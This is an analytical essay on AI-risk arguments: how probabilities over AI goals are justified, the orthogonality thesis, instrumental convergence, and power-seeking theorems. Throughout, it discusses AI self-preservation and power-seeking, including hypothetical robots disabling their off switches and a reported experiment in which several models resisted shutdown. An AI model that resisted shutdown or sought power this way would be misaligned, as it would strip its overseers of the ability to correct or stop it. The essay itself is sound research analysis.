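His example closest to AI is an artificial conscious brain in one of 4 million possible physical states, 100,000 of which are painful. He puts the probability of pain at 0.025, although the brain can have only three kinds of feeling (pain, pleasure and neutral). The brain's physical state determines how it feels. Similarly, a neural network's parameters determine its behavior, and the training process determines the parameters. If we follow Huemer, we should apply indifference to what we don't know about the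 training process and work out the probabilities of goals from there. Belrose and Pope, who don't accept his view, note that it would allow indifference about goals if goals explained behavior, as in the disputed picture of a network with a separate slot for its goal.

Huemer acknowledges that two descriptions can be equally basic, in which case the probabilities may have no definite values. We may also not know which level is the most basic, so he suggests using the most basic one we know of and revising our probabilities when we discover a more basic one. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, objects that there are several ways to divide up a single level. Huemer considers the views that laws of nature are deterministic, that they are probabilistic, and that they merely summarize what happens. Each view gets a probability of 1/3 if we list them separately.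 If we first ask whether laws merely summarize what happens, that view gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. A list of possible training methods would have the same problem.

### Does the choice of weighting matter?

A defender of the risk arguments can admit that no measure is uniquely correct and still think the choice of measure makes little difference. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that under every measure that seems reasonable, AIs care about things other than human values. One reason to think so is that human values are a very specific target, so a distribution would have to contain a lot of specific information to favor them, and almost no distribution does.

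But "almost no distribution" is also a claim about "most", applied to distributions instead of goals. It needs a measure over distributions and a reason to think that the distribution that training produces resembles a random draw. Shackel considers a similar proposal for Bertrand's problem, which he calls meta-indifference, and concludes that it fails.

Training also isn't a random source of information. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges points out that developers generally base their training objectives on human data and human concerns. Gyges compares the argument from the vastness of the space of minds to the creationist argument that functioning proteins are too rare for evolution to find. The protein that detects green light would be very unlikely to form from scratch, but it is fairly easy to make from the one that detects red, because the two are about 96% similar.

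The defender can avoid the problem by naming a family of measures and showing that friendly goals have a tiny share under every one of them. This requires no measure over the family itself, but it supports a prediction about an AI only if the family includes the distribution that training produces. Gyges's reply shows only that the size of the goal space doesn't make friendly goals unlikely, which leaves open whether training on human data makes them likely.

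### Four candidate measures

The table compares four measures in the case of shutdown and two alternatives.

| Measure over goals | Justification | Share of goals that favor shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Indifference about utilities | 1/3 |
| Permutation-symmetric | No known difference between outcomes | 1/3, if ties have measure zero |
| Simplicity-weighted | Learning seems to require a preference for simple hypotheses | Depends on the language that describes the goals |
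| Training-induced | Frequencies in the process that produces the AI | Depends on the training |

Besides depending on how we describe goals, a uniform measure over independent utilities makes learning impossible. In an example from the philosopher Schwarz, we have seen 100 of 1,000 ravens, and all of them were black. If every way of coloring the other 900 black or white is equally probable, the probability that all 900 are black is 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰. Likewise, if an AI's utilities are independent, we learn nothing about how it values one outcome by finding out how it values 100 others.

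A permutation-symmetric measure, like the one Tarsney uses, allows utilities to depend on each other. But his appeal to ignorance no longer justifies the symmetry if we know, for example, that developers rewarded the AI for accepting shutdown.

If the shortest program that specifies a goal is n bits long, a simplicity-weighted measure gives that goal a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, up to a constant factor. Unlike equal weights, these weights can have a finite total even if there are infinitely many programs. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. If we fill a memory of N bits at random, a program of n bits leaves N − n bits free, so 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ of the 2ᴺ possible fillings, a share of 2⁻ⁿ, begin with that program.

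But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose there are only three possible goals, each of which values a single outcome, and one of them is shutdown. If shutdown takes 10 bits to specify in one language and the other two goals take 12 bits each, shutdown gets two thirds of the weight. If one of the other goals takes 10 bits in a second language, and shutdown and the remaining goal take 12 each, shutdown gets only one sixth. The length of the program needed to translate between two languages limits how far their weights can differ, but this limit can be very loose. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) raises the same objection to forecasts of AI catastrophe, and argues that years without a catastrophe can't settle which forecast is right, because optimistic and pessimistic hypotheses both predict them.

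The training-induced measure is the distribution of goals that would result from repeating a training process many times with different random starting parameters. Like the probabilities for fair dice, it is justified by a physical process, and it changes when developers change the training. For example, in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

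Nobody knows this distribution for the AI systems that the risk arguments are about, or even which training process developers will use. A forecaster can average over several possible processes, but has to decide how much weight to give each. If ignorance is the only basis for the weights, the forecaster is relying on the principle of indifference again.

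## The orthogonality thesis: "more or less any final goal"

One argument for AI risk rests on the orthogonality thesis, and part of that argument needs no measure over goals. According to the thesis, as Bostrom puts it, an agent of nearly any intelligence "could in principle" have "more or less any final goal". "Could in principle" makes this a claim about which agents are possible. "More or less any" describes how wide the range of possible combinations is, without specifying how often each one occurs. Similarly, more or less any string of letters could in principle fill a typed page. Although most such strings are gibberish, most typed pages make sense because people don't choose letters at random.

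Let I(x) be the intelligence of an agent x and F(x) its final goal. The modal version of the thesis is:

For nearly every level i and nearly every goal g, ◇∃x (I(x) = i and F(x) = g)

The diamond means "it is possible that", and ∃x means "there is an agent x such that". A prediction that AIs will probably have dangerous goals needs a measure version instead:

μᵢ(D) > 1/2

Here D is the set of dangerous goals, and μᵢ is the probability distribution over the final goals of the AIs with intelligence i that developers will build. The modal formula doesn't contain μᵢ, and it applies to friendly goals as much as to dangerous ones. It is compatible with any value of μᵢ(D) from 0 to 1.

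The name of the thesis suggests something in between. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many people understand "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated", which would mean that μᵢ is the same for every level of intelligence. Even that wouldn't make dangerous goals probable. If nine in ten unintelligent systems had harmless goals, nine in ten superintelligent ones would too. According to the essay, people conclude that disaster is nearly certain by also assuming that the goals compatible with human survival are a tiny part of the goal space, and that an AI's goal is like a random sample from it. The second assumption introduces a measure that isn't part of the thesis.

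### The exceptions

"More or less" allows for exceptions. Bostrom mentions that a very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for very complex motivations, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as impressing people who want the agent to be less efficient, and goals that are too complex to use, such as one whose description would take five planets' worth of material.

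Neither author estimates how much of the goal space this removes. Measured by the number of goals, it removes a large part. If a goal is anything a program can specify, an agent with limited memory can represent only finitely many goals, which leaves out infinitely many whose programs are too long to store. There are also many self-undermining goals, since we can turn any goal into one by adding an overriding wish to become unintelligent first.

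The weight of the exceptions depends on the measure. Under a simplicity-weighted measure, the goals too long to fit in memory have a small total weight if the memory limit is high enough. By volume in the cube of utilities, almost every goal is an exception, because a digital agent can store only finitely many points exactly. These exceptions make little difference in practice, since a utility of 0.333 for shutdown will nearly always lead to the same actions as a utility of 1/3.

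So the exceptions to "more or less any" aren't few, and whether their weight is small depends on a measure that neither author specifies. The better defense of the phrase is that the exceptions are irrelevant to the question the thesis was meant to answer. Worrying about a superintelligence that counts grains of sand makes sense only if a superintelligence could have that goal, and the goal is short and doesn't mention intelligence, so it isn't one of the exceptions.

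### Why each goal might be possible

The simplest argument for the thesis is that the space of possible minds is huge, so it should contain a mind with almost any goal. A commenter on Arbital, an online encyclopedia, compared this to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers, when in fact none does. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Arbital also gives stronger arguments.

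One of these, in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, starts from a hypothetical in which aliens offer us enormous wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty planning how to make a lot of them. We would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan with a high number. This takes knowledge of the world but no opinion about whether paperclips are worth making. An agent that planned the same way and always carried out the best plan would be a paperclip maximizer, and its goal would not make it worse at planning than we are.

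Armstrong starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes whatever reward signal we give it. No computer can run AIXI, and its computable approximations need impractical amounts of computing power. But suppose an agent with that much computing power and a goal G set out to design the best real-world AI for achieving G. If no efficient AI with that goal could exist, even this designer would have to fail, and so would a human society with a million years and a strong incentive to succeed.

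These arguments support the claim that each goal, taken separately, is possible, which is what the modal version needs. Armstrong says that they don't prove the thesis for AIs that people could actually build, though he thinks they make it more likely. Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis is that some agent pursuing a given achievable goal is possible. His strong form adds that such an agent needs no extra complexity or inefficiency beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. Even the strong form is not a claim about how common each goal will be, since two kinds of agent could be equally easy to build and still be built in very different numbers.

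### Refuting a guarantee and making a prediction

The modal version is stronger than it needs to be to refute the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system must be benevolent, since one possible counterexample would be enough. Bostrom uses it this way when he warns against assuming that a superintelligence will necessarily have values we associate with wisdom in humans, such as benevolent concern for others.

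One counterexample does not weaken the claim that a superintelligence will almost certainly be benevolent, nor does it support the claim that its goals will probably be bad. The orthogonality thesis would be true whether a training method produced benevolent AIs in 999 of 1,000 runs or in only one.

The pessimistic prediction doesn't require the orthogonality thesis. If making paperclips were the only goal a superintelligence could have, the thesis would be false, but every superintelligence would still be dangerous.

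### Who infers probability from possibility?

Bostrom doesn't make this inference in the 2012 paper. In a footnote, he warns that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be practically easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or one that respects humans. He does add in the conclusion that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This is a separate claim, and he offers little support for it beyond the simplicity of such goals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he goes further, suggesting that without a special effort, the first superintelligence may have a random or very simple final goal. But that suggestion relies on the same claim about ease, which applies better to systems whose designers write down a goal than to neural networks trained on human data.

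Yudkowsky once asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of four statements he rejected. The first was the orthogonality thesis, and the last was that the other three together make unfriendly AI a critical problem. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but called this a "flimsy reason to worry", since no creature is. He thought the argument needed the premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. This premise is weaker than saying they probably will be, but it is still a claim about μᵢ(D). Yudkowsky answered Caplan's complaint about a different premise, on rapid gains in capability, by saying that "only probabilities matter", and then asked whether Caplan considered such un-nice AIs improbable. He did not argue that the orthogonality thesis settles the matter.

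Yudkowsky's other writings distinguish the two more clearly. In *AGI Ruin*, he treats the thesis as background that readers should already know and says that alignment is difficult in practice "using the techniques we actually have". In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares write that the thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to create an AI with one objective or another. Tarsney also lists the difficulty of alignment as a separate premise. Even the reconstruction that the philosophers Müller and Cannon criticize, as presented in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, concludes only that a superintelligence "might" have a goal at odds with human existence.

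*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses several later authors of reading more into the thesis than it states, but its evidence is mixed. It quotes the philosopher William MacAskill as saying that a superintelligence's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's, but he is describing a scenario from Bostrom's book. It also quotes a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues that cites Bostrom and calls an AI's goals "essentially arbitrary", which could mean either unconstrained or random. The clearest case is a comment by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He asks why we should expect to hit the target unless we have a specific reason to think we are sampling from a tiny part of an enormous space. This treats random sampling as the default, which is the principle of indifference applied to goals.

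Other papers vary the strength of the claim, but their arguments don't depend on the difference. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* first describes the thesis as the absence of in-principle restrictions on goals, and later as the idea that an AI "could well have any set of goals whatsoever". "Could well" suggests a substantial probability, but Sharadin's argument is about whether gaining resources would promote an agent's goals and doesn't depend on that probability.

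The essay's author also polled people in the effective altruism community about the thesis. In one poll, 14 of 16 respondents said that it implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In another, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and some respondents may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no logical implication", so the polls show little about how common the confusion is.

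### Moral realism

Moral realists believe there are objective moral facts. If they are right, a very intelligent agent might discover these facts and act on them. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* raises this objection. It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis can't regard education and knowledge as instruments of moral improvement.

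If understanding what is right necessarily motivated every agent to do it, the modal version would be false. Bostrom replies that moral facts could motivate every fully rational agent without motivating every intelligent one. An agent could be superb at planning but lack some faculty needed to fully comprehend morality, or have other desires strong enough to override its moral motivation. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will occur on a Tuesday. Even if this preference is irrational, the man could be very good at getting what he wants.

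One could instead define intelligence to include having reasonable goals. Arbital answers that this definition doesn't change what a paperclip maximizer can do. If it can build vast structures around stars to capture their energy, people have reason to worry about it whether or not they call it intelligent.

These replies work against the claim that intelligence guarantees morality, but a realist can instead claim that intelligent agents tend to become moral. Aaronson's remark about education is most plausible read this way, since hardly anyone thinks education improves everyone. The modal version of the thesis is compatible with such a tendency, so defending that version doesn't refute the realist's claim. A more relevant reply, from a commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, is that an AI may not have access to the moral facts, which would weaken the tendency even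 if realism is true.

### Convergence

Armstrong finds it very unlikely that all superintelligences people could design would end up with one of a few goals, whatever their designers wanted. Designers who expected their AI's goals to drift would try to prevent it, and every such attempt would have to fail. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Armstrong considers it more plausible that there are some kinds of goals a superintelligence could not have.

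*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong argues only against the claim that goals would converge whatever designers did. Goals could still be strongly correlated with intelligence. For example, most developers want AIs whose goals are compatible with human survival. If such goals turn out to be about as easy to instill as any others, most superintelligences will have them, even though other goals remain possible. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites Armstrong to predict which goals AIs will have, but it doesn't refute his conclusion about which goals are possible.

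The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the modal version itself in comments on Arbital. Yudkowsky had proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equally advanced in technology. Christiano wanted a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap would disappear as systems become more sophisticated. Even if 50% efficiency were enough, he would call the thesis very likely but consider 99% confidence in it far too high.

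Christiano's main worry was that some goals might not be stable in powerful systems, perhaps because developers can supervise only goals defined by an AI's sensory data. He thought human values were more likely than making paperclips to be among the unattainable goals. The exceptions allowed by "more or less any" would then include the goals that developers most want to instill. He noted that most plausible ways for the thesis to fail would be bad news.

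### Does training tie goals to capability?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios with a paperclip maximizer "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence and its values evolved together. *Orthogonality is expensive* summarizes a related argument by the blogger Beren, who holds that full generality takes too many resources to be practical. A system that could pursue any goal equally well would have to give up the efficiency that comes from specializing.

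Arbital accepts that particular designs can restrict an agent's goals. Some approximations of AIXI can care only about their sensory data, and it would be hard to make them care about creating diamonds in the outside world. But the thesis requires only that at least one possible agent has a given goal, and many other designs are possible. If Beren is right that unusual goals make an agent less efficient, that is a problem for the strong form of the thesis, which denies it, but not for the weak form.

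If training ties goals to capability, we need to know which goals it favors. Human data and the tasks that developers reward might produce recognizably human concerns. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the opposite, arguing that the only preferences gradient descent instills disproportionately easily are complex, weird and unintended. They add that this point is unrelated to the orthogonality thesis, and whether it is true depends on how training works.

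## Instrumental convergence: "a wide range of final goals"

We could predict some of an AI's behavior without knowing which goals training favors if that behavior served many different goals. As the philosopher Gallow puts it, Bostrom counsels humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. The value of such a prediction depends on how many goals the behavior serves, and authors have described this in very different terms.

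### Three wordings

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that certain drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his example is a chess robot. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so a sufficiently powerful one would try to stop people from unplugging it. It would also copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, because more space, time, energy and matter help with "almost all goals".

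Omohundro's claim is about what happens by default, so it would still be true if every developer successfully counteracted a drive and no AI had it. His "almost all" also seems to be about likelihood more than number. For example, he expects AIs to protect their utility functions, but he mentions an exception. An AI that valued only the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero would do best by overwriting that function. He sets this case aside because designers probably wouldn't want to build such a system. That is a reason to give such goals little weight, but it doesn't show there are few of them.

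Bostrom's formal statement is more cautious and refers to a "wide range" of goals and situations. He claims only that agents would value survival "to some degree" as a means to their goals, under a fairly wide range of conditions. Some later authors returned to the stronger wording. Ngo and colleagues credit Bostrom with the thesis that some subgoals are useful for "almost any final goal". Thorstad quotes a later paper by Ngo and Adam Bales that does the same, along with two others with the wording "wide range" or "wide variety".

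### Variety and share

"A wide range of final goals" can mean many different kinds of goals, more than half of all goals, or almost all of them. Suppose there are 100 things an AI could care about, such as paperclips, grains of sand and digits of pi. For each of them, there is one goal with no time limit and 999 goals with deadlines of 1 to 999 hours. If seizing a power plant is useful only for the goals with no time limit, then it is useful for one goal about each of the 100 things. That is a wide range in the sense of many different kinds of goals, but it includes only 100 of the 100,000 goals, or one in a thousand.

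Variety is therefore just the existential reading, repeated for each of many kinds of goal. It is enough to support one of Bostrom's conclusions, that we can't "blithely assume" that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal like calculating pi would leave people alone. But he also hopes to predict a superintelligence's behavior while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. That requires the measure reading, with weights that reflect how likely it is to have each goal.

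### Goals and situations

Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of situations as well as final goals. If we read both ranges as majorities, their order matters. For example, a café robot can either stay on or let its owner switch it off. It has one of three goals and is in one of three situations. The table shows when staying on helps it achieve its goal.

| Final goal | Customers ordered coffee and tea | Only coffee | Only tea |
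|---|---|---|---|
| Serve coffee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serve tea | Yes | No | Yes |
| Save electricity | No | No | No |

For most goals, staying on helps in most situations, since serving coffee and serving tea are each marked "yes" in two of the three situations. But it is false that in most situations, staying on helps with most goals, because this happens only when customers have ordered both drinks. An owner about to press the off switch knows the situation but not the goal, and so needs the second claim. Overall, staying on helps in only four of the nine combinations.

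Claims about almost all goals are more robust. Suppose we weight goals and situations separately, and for at least 99.5% of goals, staying on helps in at least 99.5% of situations. The exceptions then make up less than 1% of all combinations. So in at least 90% of situations, staying on helps with at least 90% of goals, because otherwise the exceptions would add up to more than 1%.

Bostrom notes that gathering more resources might not always be worthwhile. An agent may lack the technology to acquire them easily, or may arrive after its rivals have claimed everything within reach. His boldest claim, that an "extremely wide range" of goals would lead to unlimited resource acquisition, applies only to a superintelligence with no significant rivals. Tarsney likewise finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

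### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

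| Claim | What it says about power | Required reading |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | It would help with certain goals | Variety, to show that power can be useful even for harmless-sounding goals |
| Goal Pursuit | Certain agents would probably seek some of it | Measure, over the agents developers build, to predict that an AI will probably seek some power |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Certain agents would probably seek enough to disempower humanity | Measure, over the same agents in situations where they could succeed, to predict that an AI will probably try |

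Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization, because an agent can have several goals, as Thorstad does when he declines to rob a bank. Say an AI values finishing a report at 10, and taking over a company's servers would raise its chance of finishing from 0.90 to 0.95, a gain worth 0.5 to the AI. If it also values the harm to the company's customers at −1, it will leave the servers alone. We could describe everything the AI cares about with a single utility function, but we would then have to show that taking over the servers is useful on balance, which is harder than showing that it helps with the report.

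In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad applies this to self-preservation. To show that agents will probably avoid shutdown, we would have to know which goals they combine and how they weigh them. An argument for catastrophe also has to cover the situations in which an agent's actions would cause one. These may be a small part of the "wide range of situations", and an unusual one, because a catastrophe would get in the way of many goals.

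Agents seek more power under Catastrophic Goal Pursuit than under Goal Pursuit. Most people, including Thorstad, hope to be paid every month, but very few seek total control over humanity, and most would find the prospect unappealing.

All three of Thorstad's claims contain the phrase "a wide range". They differ in what the agents do and how far they go, but none specifies what share of agents do it. If "a wide range" means variety, even Catastrophic Goal Pursuit could be true when only a tiny share of the AIs developers build would seek that much power.

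### Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a well-known informal argument in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). He imagines a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. It can't do this if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere.

This supports Goal Realization well if "a wide range" means variety. The argument works for any goal that the robot hasn't yet achieved and that nobody else would achieve in its place, but it doesn't show what share of goals meet those conditions. Ngo and colleagues also point out that survival is useful only for as long as it takes to fetch the coffee. They focus instead on goals that apply over long periods or on large scales, and argue separately that training is likely to produce some. One of their reasons is that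 a network may be able to represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

The argument supports Goal Pursuit only for agents like Russell's robot, which has no other goals. Russell proposes building machines that want only to realize human values and are uncertain what those values are. Such a machine would benefit from letting a person switch it off, because it would understand that the person was preventing it from acting against human values. Survival might be useful to it in many situations, but not when people need the off switch to work.

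The coffee example is even further from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since fetching coffee takes a few minutes and little power. Bostrom does argue that limited goals can lead to unlimited acquisition. An AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check that it had made 32, provided that this has no relevant downside for the AI. Suppose the AI values success at 1, the chance of an undetected mistake starts at 1%, and each check halves it. The fourteenth check would then raise the chance of success by less than one in a million. If the AI counts the harm each check does to people as a loss of even a millionth, it will stop after thirteen.

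Some authors argue for the catastrophic claim on the grounds that developers will deploy misaligned AIs. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees, and that an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but no threat to humanity. He also doubts that superintelligent AIs would pursue crude goals regardless of the consequences, since today's language models already understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused for the right reasons. But Ngo and colleagues argue that a model's understanding of what developers want isn't enough, because the training algorithm, not the model, selects the model's goals.

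Experiments on trained models can test behavior without assuming anything about the space of possible goals. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the prompt explained how to shut down. These results show that some trained models resist shutdown in some situations, but that a few sentences in the prompt can remove most or all of that resistance. None of the situations tested involved a potential catastrophe.

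### What does it mean to promote a goal?

Sharadin argues that the seemingly obvious claim that more resources would promote almost any goal depends on what "promote" means. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it above some baseline. If the baseline is the probability if the agent did nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. Yet it does for a job applicant who will get the job only by not pestering the hiring committee. If the baseline is instead the probability without the action, suppose an email to either the department chair or the dean would secure the job, and the applicant will write to the dean if not to the chair. Writing to the chair then doesn't raise the probability, so it wouldn't count as promoting the goal, even though it guarantees success.

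Sharadin's solution is to compare actions with each other. Doing X rather than Y promotes a goal G if P(G | X) is greater than P(G | Y). So the claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete until we name the alternative. If the alternative is acquiring no resources at all, the claim is plausible but not very worrying, because agents will rarely face that choice. If the alternative is acquiring a moderate amount, the claim would be worrying, but Sharadin thinks it is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class is better off without extreme wealth.

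On another account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. This doesn't support Bostrom's claim either. An AI whose goal is to count grains of sand gets closer to that goal by counting another grain, but not merely by acquiring more computers.

Sharadin is right that the alternative matters, but even a long list of goals that don't reward extreme wealth wouldn't show what share of all goals are exceptions. The gum example may not be an exception at all. If the store might be closed, a million dollars could slightly raise the chance of getting gum, and by Sharadin's definition any increase counts as promotion. This reason to seek a million dollars would be very weak, though, and Sharadin suspects that dangerous instrumental reasons are usually weak.

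Sharadin puts the burden of proof on Bostrom. Extreme levels of resources might promote open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. But a conclusion about superintelligent agents in general also requires a claim about what proportion of them have such goals, and Bostrom doesn't defend one. Sharadin also distinguishes having resources from trying to get them. Trying to get extreme levels is harder than trying to get less and can fail more disastrously, so even an AI with an open-ended goal might do better by aiming lower.

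### Is a majority necessary?

Defenders of the risk argument can give up the claim about most goals. The power-seeking premise in Carlsmith's argument, as Thorstad presents it, is only that "some" misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. A 5% chance that an AI would try to disempower humanity would be reason enough to worry, just as few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The risk also grows with the number of systems. If each has an independent 5% chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one does is about 51% for 14 systems (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and about 92% for 50.

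This is a good reply to critics who demand a majority, but it still needs a measure. Carlsmith's "some" refers to systems that people will build, so the argument depends on the share of those systems that would seek power. A wide range of goals could lead to power-seeking whether that share is 5% or one in a billion. At one in a billion, even a thousand systems would carry a total risk of only about one in a million. The systems also may not be independent, since copies of one model are likely to share its goals. And one power-seeking system wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe, because people and other AIs may be able to stop it.

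*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on a distribution over goals. It treats the human ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about persistence. But it concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". An AI might have some reason to avoid human control under every possible goal and still never act on it, because other reasons are always stronger.

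## Theorems that count reward functions

Some theorems in reinforcement learning replace "a wide range of final goals" with an exact count. The best known are by Turner and colleagues, who asked whether power-seeking follows from the structure of an agent's environment or whether people expect it only because they imagine machines as human.

### States, visits and power

Their model has finitely many states and actions. To put the shutdown example in this form, suppose the AI can move from a start state either to shutdown, where it stays forever, or to a hallway that leads to B and C. It can stay forever in either B or C.

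A visit distribution lists how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. The AI's options are the lists it can bring about. If γ is 0.9 and the AI shuts down at once, the list has 1 for the start state and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for shutdown. If the AI goes to B, the list has 1 for the start state, 0.9 for the hallway and 8.1 for B. The total reward is the sum of each entry multiplied by its state's reward. With rewards of 0.5 for shutdown, 0.6 for B and 0 elsewhere, going to B earns 4.86 and shutting down earns 4.5.

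Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest expected total reward the agent can get from s under the reward function R, and the average is over a probability distribution over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. The hallway has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such rewards.

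These values depend on the distribution. If the AI is certain to get a reward of 1 in shutdown and 0 everywhere else, no state has more power than shutdown. Turner and colleagues count reward functions to get a result that doesn't depend on choosing one distribution.

### Counting within an orbit

In their main example, an agent can go left or right, and each way leads to a room with two states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one and has to leave the other if it visits it. If we relabel the left-hand states as right-hand states, everything the agent can do on the left becomes something it can do on the right. In their terms, the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left.

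Now take any reward function that makes going left strictly better, and swap the rewards of the two rooms, state for state. Whatever the agent could earn on the left, it can now earn on the right, so going right is strictly better. Two different reward functions are still different after the swap. Each function that favors left therefore has its own partner that favors right, and the partner belongs to the same orbit, because it assigns the same rewards to different states. So for every reward function R:

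number of functions in R's orbit that favor right ≥ number in R's orbit that favor left

This is what "most" means in the 2021 theorems, and it is weaker than the word suggests because the two numbers can be equal. If every state has the same reward, for example, the orbit has one member, which favors neither side. When the right offers strictly more options, as it does here, the theorem adds only that the reverse inequality fails for some orbit. Turner and colleagues also note that most of an orbit may rank state 1 below state 2, and most may rank state 2 below state 3, without most of it doing both.

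### The shutdown result

The theorem's result on shutdown applies to agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, so only where they end up matters. If such an agent could stay forever in at least one state other than shutdown, then in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favor ending up elsewhere as favor ending up in shutdown. An agent can't leave shutdown, so ending up elsewhere means never entering it.

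The assumption of unlimited patience matters. Suppose γ is 0.5, and we assign the rewards 0, 10, 11, 11.5 and 11.75 to the start state, the hallway, shutdown, B and C in every possible order. Shutting down is better in 70 of the 120 cases and staying on in the other 50. This is because a single step in the hallway, where the AI has no choice of reward, has half the weight in the discounted total for staying on. If the AI maximizes average reward instead, the hallway is irrelevant and staying on is better in 80 cases.

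Despite the title of the 2021 paper, the theorems also don't show that optimal policies always tend toward more power. In one environment that Turner and colleagues construct, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with 2/3, but when rewards are drawn uniformly, going northeast is optimal two times in three. Power is an average, so an extra option can raise a state's power even if going to that state is a detour under most reward functions.

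### Multiplying the count

The 2021 inequality is the same whether staying on leads to two outcomes or a million, and Turner and colleagues left open whether having more possible swaps guarantees a larger majority. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proves that a million possible swaps guarantee a larger majority than one.

Their first example has the same structure as the shutdown example. Pac-Man can die to a ghost, or survive and get either a cherry or an apple. If dying has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. No function arises twice this way, because we can see which fruit now has the highest utility and undo the swap. Functions that favor survival therefore outnumber those that favor death by at least two to one.

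In general, let A and B be two sets of outcomes. Suppose there are n permutations, each of which turns every setting that makes the agent choose A into an allowed setting that makes it choose B. Suppose also that none of the new settings arises twice. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure with this property retargetable. If an AI maximizes its utility and can choose among a million final outcomes by staying on, n is a million.

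The agent doesn't have to be a good planner. An AI that always chose the outcome with the lowest utility would also survive in four of the six cases. One that ignored utility and chose among the three outcomes at random would have a 2/3 chance of surviving in every case. The result holds because the AI survives in two of the three outcomes. It fails for an agent that chooses A whatever its setting is.

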